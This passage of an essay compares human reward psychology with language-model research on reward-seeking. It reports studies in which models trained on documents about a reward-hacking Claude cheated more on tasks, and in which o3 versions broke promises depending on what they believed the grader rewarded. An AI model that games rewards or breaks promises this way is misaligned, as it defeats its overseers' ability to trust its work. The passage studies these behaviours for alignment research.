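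Words can change a learned reaction in some of the same ways that experience can. In *Causal Beliefs and Conditioned Responses*, Peter Lovibond (2003) gave people pairs of cues followed by a mild shock. He then changed what they believed about one cue in the pair, by showing them that cue on its own or by telling them about it. Both methods changed how much they expected a shock from the other cue and how strongly their skin responded to it. But these people had already felt the shock they were expecting, so they were in the smoker's position. Expecting a shock is also different from wanting something, and in a brain-like learner, the world model could account for the changed expectation without any change in the value function.

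### Certificates for drawing

In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett compared children who knew about a reward in advance with children who found out afterwards. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for making drawings. Others made drawings and then got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing.

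A week or two later, the pens were back in the classroom and the children could play with whatever they liked. Those who had expected the certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 18% for those who had got it as a surprise and 17% for those who had got nothing.

Lepper and colleagues explained this by suggesting that children who had drawn to get a certificate might conclude that the certificate was their reason for drawing. A simpler explanation is that these children had learned to expect an award for drawing, and lost interest when no more awards came. Children who got the certificate as a surprise had less reason to expect another. Either way, the award's effect depended on when the child learned about it, and the surprise award didn't noticeably increase interest in drawing.

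Psychologists have argued for decades about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce people's interest in an activity. They found a small negative effect when people expected a tangible reward just for taking part. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) objected that this analysis had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones. In their own analysis of 128 experiments, expected tangible rewards clearly reduced the time people later chose to spend on interesting activities, while unexpected rewards did not. Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce (2001) replied with an analysis of 145 experiments. They again found that rewards reduced interest in some conditions, but also that rewards increased interest in tasks people had thought dull.

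Both sides accept that promising a prize just for doing something enjoyable can make people less keen on it later. They disagree mainly about whether this is a serious concern for schools and employers, and about the effects of rewards that depend on how well someone does.

The trash robot had no interest in trash before the rewards began, so it is more like a person given a dull task. The drawing study therefore doesn't imply that telling the robot about the button would destroy a love of tidying. It does suggest that a robot that knows about the button press while it works may come to treat the work as a way to get the press. Byrnes's plan depends on this when the supervisor offers a press in exchange for a job.

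### Language models that read about reward

Researchers can control what a language model reads about reward and when. But Byrnes argues that a model that has had only its initial training on text produces what it expects to come next, so its design doesn't separate expecting from wanting. If it reads that models like itself cheat, it may cheat because the text usually continues that way. A brain-like learner could believe the same text without wanting to cheat.

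Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described a Claude that is driven to maximize reward and often cheats to get it, and the other described a Claude that never cheats. Neither set contained examples of cheating. The largest model cheated on 4.7% of test tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second.

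Both sets made that model reason about reward more often, raising the rate from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set and to 2.2% with the second. Some of the documents about the honest Claude said that following the user's wishes was the best way to maximize reward, which may be why they had this effect. A supervisor who told her robot that honest work earns the most presses might also make it think about presses more often.

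Realistic further training removed the worst behaviour and weakened most of the other effects. But another experiment suggests that early knowledge can matter even when it seems to have worn off. The researchers took models that had read the documents but hardly ever pursued reward after further training, and used reinforcement learning to train them on a simple task that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more as a result, but those that had read about the reward-driven Claude also became much more likely to pursue reward. The earlier reading seems to have affected what the later rewards strengthened, as we would expect from the first column of the table. Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and they used far more text on this subject than a model would normally read.

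A second group of experiments changed what models believed after they had received many rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that tempted versions of OpenAI's o3 to break a promise. The late version broke its promise in most cases before it read anything about the grader, so the large gap between its two copies came almost entirely from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. With the earlier version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of promise-breaking well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

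They also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as which of two ways of writing a loop the grader prefers. To check that a model wasn't just following whatever it had read, they attributed the opposite preference to the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

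New information about the source of reward changed o3's behaviour without any new rewards, but this may support the pessimist less than it seems to, because o3 could have known about graders from its initial training on text, before its first reward. The documents told it what the grader rewarded, not that a grader existed. o3 was therefore more like a smoker hearing about a better cigarette than like somebody reading about cocaine. The earlier version's weaker response also fits this explanation, since that version had received less reward while able to think about graders.

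The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

### How common a thought has to be

Turner's original argument was that reward can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the AI doesn't have any. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point precisely, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which, roughly, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with reward. The researchers trained a very small model in which they could calculate every quantity exactly, and the equation matched the changes very closely. If none of the model's possible outputs showed a trait, training could neither increase nor decrease it.

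Suppose the robot earns 0.1 more reward on average when it thinks about the button during a job. The covariance is then 0.1 times the share of jobs on which it has the thought, times the share on which it doesn't. This is 0 if it never has the thought, about 0.001 if it has the thought on one job in a hundred, and 0.025 if it has the thought on half of its jobs. Telling the robot about the button before training could therefore make the habit grow much faster from the start. If the thought doesn't help it earn reward, the covariance is 0 however often the thought occurs.

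Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to provide common ground for testing arguments that people now make only in words. Applying it to the button would mean recording how often a learner thinks about the press at each stage, and whether it does better on those occasions. These measurements would still miss that a brain-like learner can come to value a press that it merely watches.

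Keeping the learner ignorant of where its reward comes from may also protect less when it does many kinds of work. In *Physics of RL*, a learner that starts out less likely to reason about reward can still end up doing so almost all the time if its training is varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line, so each tenfold cut in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.
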